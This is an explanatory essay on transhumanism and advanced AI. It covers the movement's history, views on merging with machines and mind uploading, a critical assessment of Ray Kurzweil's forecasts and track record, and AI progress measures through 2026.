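# Transhumanism and advanced AI: merging with machines, human enhancement and personal identity

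## What is transhumanism, and what do transhumanists think of advanced AI?

Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to exceed the present limits of human bodies and minds. Its supporters hope to slow or end ageing, raise intelligence, and give people more control over their moods and desires. Transhumanism is also a movement, which took its present form in the late 1980s and the 1990s, and its members have argued about artificial intelligence for most of its history.

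The usual definition of transhumanism comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *The Transhumanist FAQ* (Bostrom, 2003) says that transhumanists affirm "the possibility and desirability of fundamentally improving the human condition through applied reason". Many opponents accept the possibility but reject the desirability. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) observes that "bioconservatives", who oppose using technology to expand human capacities, worry more that it might succeed than that it might fail.

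### The vocabulary

Human enhancement means raising a healthy person's capacities, as opposed to curing illness. A drug that restores memory in a patient with dementia is a treatment, but it counts as an enhancement when a healthy student takes it. Some enhancements, called positional goods, are worth having only while other people lack them. Bostrom gives extra height as an example and thinks society has no reason to promote it. A stronger immune system, by contrast, benefits a person even if everyone else has one too.

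A posthuman is a being descended or developed from humans whose capacities far exceed those of any present human. Bostrom imagines people becoming posthuman through many small changes that add up, or by uploading their minds to a computer and improving themselves there. He also says a posthuman could be a wholly synthetic AI. This stretches the definition considerably, since no human develops into such a machine, and transhumanists disagree about whether it could count as humanity's descendant. "Transhuman" refers to the stage between human and posthuman, which a transhumanist need not claim to have reached.

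Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work a human can. Writers disagree about how to test for it. Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that a computer should be able to pass for a human in a typed conversation. Bostrom thought it mattered more, in practice, whether computers could match people at tasks that need general reasoning. A forecast date for AGI therefore means little unless we know which test the forecaster had in mind.

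A superintelligence is an intelligence that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. In *FAQ*, an email from the movement's early days, Bostrom (1998) deliberately left open whether it would run on a digital computer, a human brain with extra circuitry, or something else. On this definition, a person might become a superintelligence rather than face one as a rival. Bostrom also distinguished speed from quality, pointing out that a dog's brain would not gain a human intellect however much it was sped up. He called a mind that is like a human's but runs a thousand times faster a weak superintelligence. A strong superintelligence would also be qualitatively smarter.

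"Singularity" has the least settled meaning of these terms. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about progress so rapid that human affairs as we know them could not continue. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design a still better machine, since designing machines is itself intellectual work. He expected the repetition of this process to produce an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction author, predicted in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil instead uses "singularity" for the time around 2045 when he expects people to keep up with AI by merging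 with it, multiplying their own intelligence.

"Merger" here means joining human brains with AI so closely that the two work as one mind. The hardware would be some form of brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that links the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or writing signals to it.

Another route would replace the biological brain. Whole brain emulation means building a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Mind uploading is whole brain emulation done with the aim that the person continues in the computer. In the scan-and-copy version, as Bostrom describes it, technicians would first record how the brain's neurons connect, perhaps by slicing the tissue and photographing it with an electron microscope. They would probably also need to record the strength and stability of each connection, and the levels of hormones and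 other chemicals that act across whole regions. They would then combine this map with mathematical models of each type of neuron and run the result on a powerful computer. Gradual replacement would achieve something similar by swapping the parts of a working brain for artificial ones a little at a time.

Whether a person survives either procedure depends on what makes them who they are. In a companion email, Bostrom (1998) made the case for uploading conditional on thinking that the essence of yourself is information, meaning your memories, values, attitudes and emotions. Many transhumanists, though by no means all, hold patternism, the view that a person is such a pattern and survives wherever the pattern continues.

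### From Huxley to Humanity+

The movement's name goes back to *Transhumanism*, a five-page essay published in 1957 by Julian Huxley, an English biologist who had been the first director-general of UNESCO. Huxley compared humanity to a managing director of evolution, appointed without being asked or trained. He believed the species could transcend itself if it wished, and he suggested the name "transhumanism" for this belief, which he described as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". He wanted better education, techniques of spiritual development, towns that were not ugly, and a policy to restrain population growth. The essay does not discuss machines or propose altering the body.

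The writer F. M. Esfandiary came closer to the modern idea. He taught at the New School for Social Research in New York in the 1960s and gathered a circle of optimistic futurists called the UpWingers. He renamed himself FM-2030 because, according to the website Critical Posthumanism, he hoped to celebrate his hundredth birthday in 2030. His book *Are You a Transhuman?* (1989) included questionnaires that scored how transhuman readers were. Prostheses, plastic surgery, frequent travel and the rejection of traditional family life all raised the score. Bostrom objected that nobody had explained why plastic surgery or frequent travel brought anyone closer to being posthuman.

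Transhumanism began as a philosophy with Max More, a British philosopher who had moved to California and changed his surname from O'Connor as a reminder always to improve. In 1988 he and Tom W. Bell launched the magazine *Extropy*, and in 1990 he published an essay that set out transhumanism as a philosophy of life. More says Huxley's earlier use of the word came to light only years later. Huxley had used it to mean "man remaining man", whereas More's 1990 definition, which he repeats in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, refers to carrying the evolution of intelligent life "beyond its currently human form".

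More's followers called themselves extropians, after "extropy", a word coined as the metaphorical opposite of entropy. They were mostly libertarians, suspicious of central planning and impatient with limits of every kind. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) described people integrating intelligent technology into themselves "in a posthuman synthesis", so the idea of merging with machines is much older than current AI.

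In 1998 Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, later renamed Humanity+, partly to win academic respectability and partly to avoid what critics saw as the cultishness of earlier gatherings. By 2005 it had about 3,000 members in more than a hundred countries, and social democrats had joined the libertarians. The sociologist James Hughes, for example, wanted governments to regulate enhancement for safety and make it available to all.

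Also in 1998, an international group of 22 people wrote *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998), which Humanity+ adopted in a revised form in 2009. The declaration calls for wide personal choice over enhancement and urgent work to reduce existential risks, those that threaten humanity's survival or its whole future. The revised text mentions artificial minds once, as beings whose well-being counts alongside that of humans and animals. The signatories took no position on whether anyone should build a superintelligence, or on what people should do if somebody did.

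### Five attitudes to advanced AI

Transhumanists do not share a single view of advanced AI. Bostrom reported in 2005 that some thought a singularity likely, while others expected no sudden change from AI. The five attitudes below matter most to the present argument. Some people who hold them are not transhumanists, and one person can hold more than one.

Kurzweil wants people to merge with AI. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), a collection of short statements by prominent figures, he argues that AI "did not come from Mars" but was made by people, and is one more way they expand how they think. He believes this expansion is what makes us human. On this view, a person who merged with AI would be doing what humans have always done, but faster.

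Elon Musk, who co-founded the BCI company Neuralink in 2016, wants much the same technology because he worries about AI. He has argued that unenhanced people will end up like house cats to a far cleverer AI, and that a fast link between brain and computer might prevent this. This is a form of the competition argument, which holds that people must be enhanced to avoid losing their livelihood or their control to AI. Others with similar fears turn to genetics. Vesoulis (2026), in *Unnatural Selection*, an article for the magazine Mother Jones, describes technologists and investors who fund companies that screen embryos, mainly against disease but also for traits such as intelligence. She harshly criticizes the AI investors among them, who in her view dream of engineering an escape from a danger they created.

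The economist Robin Hanson and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg focus on moving human minds into computers, which would make some of the fast minds running there human. Hanson, who has studied since the 1990s what an economy of uploads would be like, argues that emulation could arrive before other kinds of AGI because it requires copying a brain accurately, not understanding how it thinks. His work is more forecast than recommendation. Sandberg, who published a technical roadmap for whole brain emulation with Bostrom in 2008, also sees a personal benefit: if the puzzles about identity have a good answer, an emulated person could keep backup copies and need not die.

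Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, accepts AI as humanity's heir. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) expected machines to equal human intelligence by 2028. He estimated the computing power this would require by comparing the retina, the best understood large part of the human nervous system, with computer programs that do roughly the same job, a method he also explains in *After Life*. Scaling the comparison up to the whole brain gave about 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second, assuming very efficient software. Bostrom also gave a cruder estimate, which multiplies 100 billion neurons by a thousand connections per neuron, a hundred signals per second and ten instructions per signal. The result is 10<sup>17</sup> instructions per second, a thousand times Moravec's figure, and both estimates leave open how to write the software.

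Moravec called such machines children because he expected them to inherit human culture, as quotations collected by organism.earth show. Our remote ancestors inherited nearly everything they were through their genes, but people now receive a large and growing share through culture, much of it stored outside the body in libraries and computers. Moravec argued that once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture will pass directly from one generation of machines to the next without needing biological humans, and human DNA will be "out of a job". He wrote of a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny", but insisted that its future is not oblivion.

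This forecast may prove right or wrong, but the argument for accepting the outcome depends heavily on the comparison with children. Parents mostly accept that their children will outlive and perhaps outdo them, but they expect something they care about to live on in those children, and nothing in the evolutionary story guarantees that self-improving machines would keep any of it. Moravec also minded that so much of a person's mind dies with the body, which gave him some sympathy with uploading. People still link the ideas of machine descendants and uploading. *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) describes a dinner in Silicon Valley at which the host congratulated his guests, all of whom worked in AI, on being the last generation that would have to think about biological procreation, since they could upload themselves instead. This is one guest's paraphrase of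 one host, so it does not show how common the opinion is.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want to halt AI and enhance people first. In 2005, Bostrom described Yudkowsky as trying to work out how to program a human-friendly superintelligence that would base its goals on what people would decide if they were better informed and better able to reflect. But twenty years later, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Soares argued that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence care about human survival, so governments should stop anyone from building one. They see smarter humans as a better hope for eventually solving the problem.

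Yudkowsky and Soares oppose the development of advanced AI, which Kurzweil wants to merge with, though they still favour nearly every other technology on the transhumanist list. Their opposition breaks with the movement's habits. When the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed in 2000 that humanity give up research into AI, nanotechnology and genetics, critics replied that a ban was unrealistic, would forfeit great benefits and might drive the work underground. Even the most risk-minded transhumanists, according to More, thought that attempts to block progress would only make things more dangerous.

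### What they share and what they dispute

All five attitudes start from the belief that the present human form is an early stage and that machines could come to outthink people. According to More, most transhumanists also think the mind is a physical process that could in principle run on something other than living tissue. Uploading makes no sense without that belief. More rightly insists that no particular prediction is essential to transhumanism, so if Kurzweil gets a date wrong, that counts against his forecasting more than against the philosophy.

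The first dispute is about timing. Musk, Yudkowsky and Soares all want more capable people, but Musk wants to enhance them while AI continues to advance rapidly. That can help only if the enhancements are powerful enough and arrive soon enough. If implants, genetic enhancement and brain emulation will all come too late, the remaining options are to slow AI down or rely on some other way to keep it under human control.

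Even if they come in time, it is unclear what the human half of a merger would contribute. If the machine half did nearly all the thinking, an outside observer might struggle to tell Kurzweil's merged person from one of Moravec's machine heirs with a human attached. The human also might not survive. The philosopher Susan Schneider, who appears beside Kurzweil in the Fortune collection, warns that people who enhance themselves radically may end their lives in the process without knowing it. If she is right, merger and uploading could succeed as engineering and still end the lives of the people who undergo them. This objection matters less to Moravec than to the others, because he thinks the future can go well even if no one alive today is in it. Whether that future would be good or catastrophic is a question about values, which brain science cannot settle.

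Bostrom wrote that transhumanists want a world in which people may choose to remain unenhanced and others respect that choice. But according to the competition argument, which also comes from within the movement, people who remain unenhanced will lose their work or their say in what happens. The two views are hard to reconcile unless somebody protects the people who decline enhancement.

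## What has Kurzweil forecast, and how have his forecasts fared?

Whether people could merge with AI before it outpaces them depends partly on dates, and few transhumanists have published as many dates as Ray Kurzweil. He first became known as an inventor, whose machines read print in any typeface and spoke it aloud for blind people. He says he began to study the pace of technology because most inventions fail through bad timing, and the habit grew into a series of books about the future. Four of his forecasts bear directly on the merger:

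- A machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. Kurzweil predicted this in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and repeated it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024).
- People will reach "longevity escape velocity" between 2029 and 2035. From then on, medical progress would add at least a year to a person's remaining life expectancy for every year that passed. Kurzweil gave these dates in Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), a radio interview about the newest book.
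- Nanobots, computerized devices the size of blood cells, will link the brain wirelessly to AI in the cloud during the 2030s. They would connect to the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, where Kurzweil thinks our reasoning happens. He describes the devices on the website for *How to Create a Mind* (2012), and the 2024 book keeps the same decade for the link.
- By 2045 this link will have multiplied human intelligence enormously. The 2005 book put the Singularity at the point when each year's new computers would be a billion times as powerful as all human brains together. The 2024 book has people extending their minds "many millions-fold" by that date.

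Kurzweil also treats the 2029 forecast as a forecast of AGI, which he described in the radio interview as a computer that can do anything a human can do. A machine could pass for human in a typed conversation without meeting that definition, so the two parts of the forecast may come true at different times.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil gets his dates from what he calls the law of accelerating returns. It holds that information technologies improve exponentially, or by roughly the same factor in every equal stretch of time. He argues that this happens because engineers use each generation of a technology to design the next, so every advance makes the following one easier.

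His main evidence is a chart of how many calculations per second one dollar has bought since 1939, adjusted for inflation. The figure rises from 0.000007 for the earliest machine he cites to 135 billion for the latest, from 2023. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the page is a tenfold increase, the points lie close to a straight line. Kurzweil estimates that computing power per dollar doubles about every sixteen months, which fits his claim that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he wrote the 2024 book as it had in 2005.

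This is a broader claim than Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) describes Moore's law as the fifth technology to carry the trend. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes in the 1950s, they turned to transistors, and later to integrated circuits. Progress in each technology followed an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the technology neared its limits. But a new S-curve began as the old one flattened, and Kurzweil argues that together the curves make one long exponential.

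The physicist Theodore Modis disagrees with Kurzweil, arguing in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that natural growth follows a logistic curve rather than staying exponential. The curve's formula is *M* / (1 + e<sup>−*k*(*t*−*t*₀)</sup>), where *M* is a ceiling, *k* sets the speed and *t*₀ is the halfway point. Far below the ceiling, a logistic curve looks almost exactly like an exponential one, so we can't tell from a century of smooth data which one we are on. Kurzweil can reply that computing has already passed several ceilings. He accepts that physics sets a final limit but calculates that we won't reach it until late this century.

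Growth in computing had not flattened by 2023, which supports Kurzweil's side of the argument so far. But his reply assumes that someone will invent a successor each time a technology reaches its limits, and five past successes don't guarantee another. Forecasts further in the future depend on more successors, so Modis's objection weakens the 2045 forecast much more than the 2029 one.

It is also unclear which technologies follow Kurzweil's law. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* objects that he chose favourable examples and left out the many technologies that broke the pattern. Kurzweil says that the law covers only information technologies, and he mocks critics who ask why nobody sells an eight-blade razor. That answers the razor example, but he also counts medicine as an information technology, on the ground that scientists can now read genomes and simulate biology on computers.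 Cheaper sequencing doesn't show that cures arrive at the same exponential pace, and two of his four forecasts depend on something like that.

### How he gets to 2045

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the calculation in the 2005 book. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10<sup>17</sup> calculations per second by the early 2030s. He also expected the world to spend at least a trillion dollars (10<sup>12</sup>) a year on computing. A trillion dollars is a billion lots of $1,000, so one year's new computers would provide

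10<sup>9</sup> × 10<sup>17</sup> = 10<sup>26</sup> calculations per second.

Kurzweil put the capacity of all living human brains at 10<sup>26</sup> as well, or 10<sup>16</sup> for each of ten billion people. So in the early 2030s, people would be manufacturing as much computing capacity each year as all human brains have combined.

Kurzweil places the Singularity in the mid-2040s, when he expected $1,000 to buy 10<sup>26</sup> calculations per second and the computing power produced in a year to be a billion times that of all human brains. He doesn't place it in the early 2030s, when a year's production would only match all human brains, because he thinks the change wouldn't yet be profound enough. AI Impacts finds it unclear why the threshold should be a billion. If the machines built each year from the early 2030s matched humanity's thinking power, something drastic would presumably happen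 well before they exceeded it a billion times over. AI Impacts also notes that Kurzweil counts the computers built in a year when he needs the total in use, though this makes little difference if computers last only a few years.

The growth rate is a bigger problem. Going from 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> takes about thirty doublings. To fit them between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s, computing power per dollar would have to double roughly every six months. Kurzweil expected the doubling time itself to keep shrinking, and in 2010 he still called the growth "doubly exponential". But in 2024 he reported a doubling time of sixteen months and described the chart as an absolutely straight line. At that constant rate, thirty doublings would take forty years.

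The table below reruns his calculation with his newer figures. It starts from 135 billion calculations per second per dollar in 2023, keeps spending at a trillion dollars a year, and doubles computing power per dollar every sixteen months.

| Calculations per second in one brain | New computers each year equal all human brains | They equal a million times all brains | They equal a billion times all brains |
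|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>14</sup> | 2027 | 2053 | 2067 |
| 10<sup>16</sup> | 2036 | 2062 | 2076 |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 2040 | 2067 | 2080 |

All three brain estimates have defenders. The website for *How to Create a Mind* gives 10<sup>14</sup>, which is also Moravec's figure, and says the 2005 book used a range up to 10<sup>16</sup> to be conservative. In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil had used 2 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Merkle, in *Brain limits*, reaches about 10<sup>16</sup> by multiplying 10<sup>15</sup> connections between neurons by ten impulses a second. The highest figure, 10<sup>17</sup>, is the cruder of the two estimates Bostrom discussed.

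The disagreement about the brain matters fairly little. If Kurzweil's estimate is wrong by a factor of a hundred, the date moves by about nine years, and this tolerance for error is the real strength of arguing from exponential growth. The threshold and the doubling time matter more. With his original threshold of a billion, no row comes within twenty years of 2045. The lowest brain estimate, a threshold of a million, and a doubling every year, a rate he also mentioned in the radio interview, together give 2046. But that threshold is a thousand times lower than the one that originally produced 2045, so the date seems to have stayed the same after the argument for it changed.

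All this concerns only hardware speed. Kurzweil estimated that matching a brain takes 10<sup>14</sup> calculations per second. The fastest supercomputer of 2012 was already a hundred times faster than that, but nobody could make it think like a brain. In the radio interview he lowered the requirement to about a trillion calculations per second, though he may have misspoken. His chart puts the price of that much computing at roughly seven dollars in 2023. If either estimate of the requirement is right, hardware stopped being the obstacle some time ago, and the 2029 date depends on software.

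### The complexity brake

Kurzweil agrees that fast hardware is "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, that is, working out its methods and copying them. He argued that brain scanners were doubling in resolution every year and that working models followed soon after the data. AI Impacts points out that he never measured how quickly understanding of the brain was growing compared with how much was needed.

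Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen thought understanding of the brain would grow too slowly for Kurzweil's forecasts. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, Allen proposed a "complexity brake", meaning that progress slows as researchers go deeper. He argued that evolution has shaped every structure in the brain for a particular job, so understanding one structure still leaves all the others to explain. Allen also dismissed Watson, the IBM program that beat the best human players at the quiz show Jeopardy!, as brittle and useless outside its own areas.

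Kurzweil replied that the brain is simpler than it looks. By his count, the genome contains only about 25 million bytes of information, so the design from which a brain grows can't be very long. He also believes that the neocortex repeats one basic circuit, a pattern recognizer, some 300 million times, so researchers who understand one copy understand much of the rest. He said that Watson's "specific areas" were broad, since they included all of Wikipedia. Ridley found the reply persuasive.

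The genome argument is weaker than it sounds. A short set of instructions can produce something very complicated, and an adult's brain also contains everything that person has learned, so knowing the genome doesn't tell you how a particular adult's neurons connect.

AI advanced by a route that neither Kurzweil nor Allen had focused on. The systems that now write essays and computer programs came from training large neural networks on enormous amounts of text. Researchers borrowed the general idea of a network from the brain, but they didn't need to reverse-engineer the brain itself. So the brake Allen described did not stop AI, although he may well have been right that the brain is very hard to understand.

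Kurzweil can claim some credit here even though his mechanism was wrong, because cheaper hardware did lead to better software in the case of neural networks, roughly as he had promised. In the 2024 book he recalls visiting the neural network pioneer Frank Rosenblatt in 1964. Rosenblatt suspected that stacking many layers of artificial neurons would overcome the limits of his single-layer machine, but he died before he could test the idea. For decades such networks needed more computing power than anyone could afford. They began to work in the 2010s, when computing became cheap enough.

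The brake still matters for the merger, though. Training a chatbot doesn't require knowing how neurons store a memory, but a company can hardly add new layers to someone's neocortex without knowing how the existing ones work.

### Kurzweil's record, by his own count and by others'

Kurzweil says that 86 percent of his forecasts for 2009 were right. Admirers often repeat the figure, as Luu notes in *Futurist predictions*. It comes from Kurzweil's 2010 essay, in which he graded 147 of his own predictions from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The 86 percent combines the first two groups.

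Kurzweil calls a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a year or two. He defends this standard by saying that the book made its forecasts by decade and that his critics had said he was wrong by decades or centuries. The standard is reasonable for judging whether his general picture of the future is sound. It is less helpful for predicting when humans will merge with machines, since the date is most of what we want to know about the merger.

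He also interpreted the wording of his predictions loosely when he graded them. He had predicted that people would commonly have computers embedded in their clothing and jewellery, and he marked this correct because they carried phones in their shirt pockets and clipped music players to their sleeves. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He marked this essentially correct after counting the printer on the desk and the separate cores inside a single processor.

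The science journalist John Rennie attacked this way of marking in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010). He went through individual examples rather than calculating a rival score. His best example is a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010. This was false if taken literally. If it meant that people would carry small devices instead of using desktop machines, Rennie says, it was already true of many people in the audience, so it was hardly a prediction. He makes a similar point about Kurzweil's famous forecast of the internet, published in 1990, because the French were already using nearly three million Minitel terminals in 1987 to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers.

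Rennie also reports that in January 2010 Kurzweil said the same book contained 108 predictions, of which 89 were entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, or 94 percent in total. By October he counted 147 predictions and put the score at 86 percent. The book hadn't changed, so the number of predictions depends on how one divides up its sentences, and so does any percentage based on that number.

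Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University, asked volunteers to grade Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. *Assessing Kurzweil the results* (2013) reports much lower grades than Kurzweil had given himself. The volunteers rated slightly under a third of the predictions true, about a third false, and the rest somewhere in between.

Armstrong later repeated the exercise with the book's forecasts for 2019. He divided them into 105 statements, and 34 volunteers rated them on a five-point scale from true to false, although not everyone finished the list. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results as 12 percent true, 12 percent weakly true, 10 percent undecided, 15 percent weakly false and 52 percent false. The volunteers agreed unanimously on only five statements, all of which they rated false. All five were about virtual reality or related technologies,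 such as a fully convincing artificial sense of touch. Kurzweil did much better on privacy, where he foresaw that people would protect themselves with almost unbreakable encryption while databases recorded nearly everything they did.

The volunteers' scores have weaknesses too. One of the 2009 volunteers pointed out that Kurzweil lost a point for predicting intelligent long-distance roads, then gained one for predicting that local roads would still be conventional. Many of the predictions also depend on the same trend in computing, so they tend to be right or wrong together. And nobody has scored a comparable list by another well-informed person from 1999, so we can't tell how good it is to be right about a third of the time. It may be quite good, given how specific many of the predictions were.

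The volunteers established that the 86 percent figure is unreliable. They also found that Kurzweil's twenty-year forecasts did worse than his ten-year ones, which is a reason to doubt a forecast made in 2005 about 2045. A reader who had graded the earlier forecasts noticed that Kurzweil tended to overestimate changes in hardware and biology, while his forecasts about software held up better. For example, he wrongly expected computers made from carbon nanotubes, but speech recognition and automatic translation did arrive, in some cases late.

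### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

Kurzweil made one forecast with precise terms in 2002, when he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The $20,000 stake, plus interest, will go to a charity the winner chooses. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

Turing left most of the details of his test open, so the two men wrote their own rules, which Kurzweil (2002) sets out in *A wager on the Turing test*. Three human judges exchange typed messages with four candidates, one computer and three people. Each judge talks to each candidate for two hours, for a total of 24 hours of conversation. No one taking part may be enhanced with a neural implant, an outside computer or engineered genes.

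To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three human candidates.

Kurzweil has not used weak evidence to claim that his Turing test forecast came true. When the organizers of a 2014 contest announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test, he found it lacking and posted a transcript to show why. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims before a real success.

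The bet runs until the end of 2029 unless a machine passes sooner. In September 2025, forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus gave Kurzweil an 85 percent chance of winning (*Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, 2020). Kurzweil wrote a film in which a computer fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He admits that Kapor would collect the money in that case, but thinks his own vision of the future would still be "essentially correct".

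We will learn less about AI from the bet than the two men probably hoped in 2002. Kurzweil points out that a very capable machine would have to hide its abilities to pass as human, since a candidate that solves any mathematics problem instantly is obviously not a person. AI companies have little reason to build a system that hides its abilities convincingly for two hours at a time, so AI could overtake people at most intellectual work while the bet remains unsettled.

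### The AI forecasts in late 2026

When Kurzweil first named 2029, few experts took the date seriously. He recalls a Stanford conference at which the average estimate was a hundred years. As late as 2018, according to his newest book, a survey of AI experts pointed to around 2060. The consensus then moved toward his date. On Metaculus, the expected date fell from the 2040s or 2050s to 2029 by May 2022, and for a while it was earlier than his.

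Measured progress since then has been very fast. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. A later correction cut the figures for recent systems by up to a fifth. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR rated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks.

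ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, tests systems on unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7 percent in September on the setup used to compare different companies' systems. When the test came out in March, the best score was half a percent. Astra scored 99.9 percent on a second setup, with features OpenAI designed to manage the system's memory. Even so, the foundation doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

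An AI system that succeeds half the time at a well-defined task is not yet a reliable colleague, and tasks with clear answers are the easiest to test. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and stronger systems have come out since, but the results suggest that carrying out research and judging what is worth concluding from it are separate skills.

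Forecasters still disagree about AGI by decades, and much of the gap comes from how they define it. In July 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI, which must pass a few tests, including a typed conversation and an old video game. The median was October 2032 for a fuller version, which must also pass a long Turing test with hostile questioning and assemble a model car from instructions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) uses an even stricter definition, under which AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who have unusually good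 prediction records. The institute has warned that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Kurzweil thinks such disagreements arise because we all see a task as uniquely human until a machine manages it, and then question whether it takes real intelligence. In October 2014, the neuroscientist and AI researcher Tomaso Poggio said that describing the contents of a picture would be among the hardest things for a machine to do, and thought it was at least twenty years away. The following month, Google showed a program that could do it. Poggio then questioned whether the ability amounted to real intelligence. Kurzweil has a point, but critics can also reasonably conclude from each success that the task was a worse test of intelligence than they had believed.

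On the present evidence, 2029 is a reasonable date for AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do at a computer, but it looks too early for AI that can do anything a human can, which is what Kurzweil predicted. Either way, he was much closer than the experts who laughed at him in 1999, and this is his best forecast. But it is only one forecast, and it is about software, where he has always done best.

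### The biological forecasts

Kurzweil's biological forecasts are less plausible than his AI forecast, which assumes that a long trend will continue. His forecast about ageing depends on a trend changing sharply, and soon.

Kurzweil describes longevity escape velocity as the point at which scientific progress gives people back a full year of remaining life for each year they live. In 2024, he said, progress was giving back about four months a year, so people were losing only eight. He adds that reaching this point would not guarantee immortality, since people could still die in an accident or from a disease without a cure.

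The yearly gain in life expectancy must triple in five to eleven years, from four months to twelve, to meet Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 to 2035. The history he cites gives little sign of such acceleration. In his 2010 essay, he puts life expectancy at 37 two centuries ago and near 80 today, an average gain of about two and a half months a year, and describes past medical progress as linear. Much of that gain came from saving children, which does nothing to keep an eighty-year-old alive. Kurzweil answers that biology has since become an information technology and that its progress will now speed up.

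Parts of biomedical research have sped up. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by about 99.997 percent, according to Kurzweil's 2024 book, and in 2022 the program AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of some 200 million proteins. Kurzweil also often cites Moderna's Covid vaccine, which he says the company chose in two days with the help of AI. But Moderna then spent most of 2020 testing it on people, including a final trial with around 30,000 volunteers, and computers could do little to speed up that testing. A treatment for ageing would take much longer to test, because researchers have to wait to see whether people who take it live longer. Even if an AI designed an effective drug in 2029, we would probably not know by 2035 whether it added a year of life for every year that passed.

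Kurzweil expects simulated trials to remove the delay. This might happen eventually, but a simulation good enough to replace a trial would have to predict what a drug does throughout a living body over decades, and its predictions can only be checked against real patients. He has been too hopeful about medicine before. Rennie recalls that in 1999 Kurzweil had high hopes for drugs that starve tumours of their blood supply. In the book, an imaginary visitor from the future tells him that these drugs have ended most cancers as a major killer, and he replies that he hadn't been willing to predict that. The exchange let him present the forecast without being accountable for it. The drugs have not ended most cancers as a major killer.

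Kurzweil based his forecast of nanobots in the 2030s on size. He measured the volume of technology shrinking about a hundredfold per decade and worked out when computers would be as small as blood cells. A hundredfold drop in volume makes a device only about five times narrower, so this part of the forecast is not absurd. But the devices would also need power, and they would have to get from the bloodstream to the right neurons, exchange signals with them without doing damage, and stay safe for years in very large numbers. We can't predict from trends in computing when engineers will manage any of this. The brain implants of 2026 are far from such devices, since surgeons still have to put them in one patient at a time.

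Kurzweil predicts in his 2024 book that AI will become an extension of ourselves "rather than AI being a competitor". For that to happen, the nanobots connecting our brains to AI must arrive soon after the AI itself. If he is roughly right about AI but decades too early about the nanobots, people will live alongside machines cleverer than themselves for a long time before they can merge with them. He has no forecast for that period, which is the one that most worries transhumanists who see AI as a rival.

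## Why do some transhumanists say people must be enhanced to keep pace with AI?

In 2001 the German magazine Focus asked the physicist Stephen Hawking whether intelligent robots or a genetically engineered "super race" was more likely to succeed humanity. Newspapers then reported that he wanted people to change their DNA to stay ahead of computers. Angelica (2001), in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*, attributed the error to translation from English into German and back, and published his original answer. Hawking thought genetic engineering would improve people, but slowly, because each change would take about 18 years to show its effect, while computers doubled their speed and memory every 18 months. At that rate, computers would become about 4,000 times as powerful in those 18 years.

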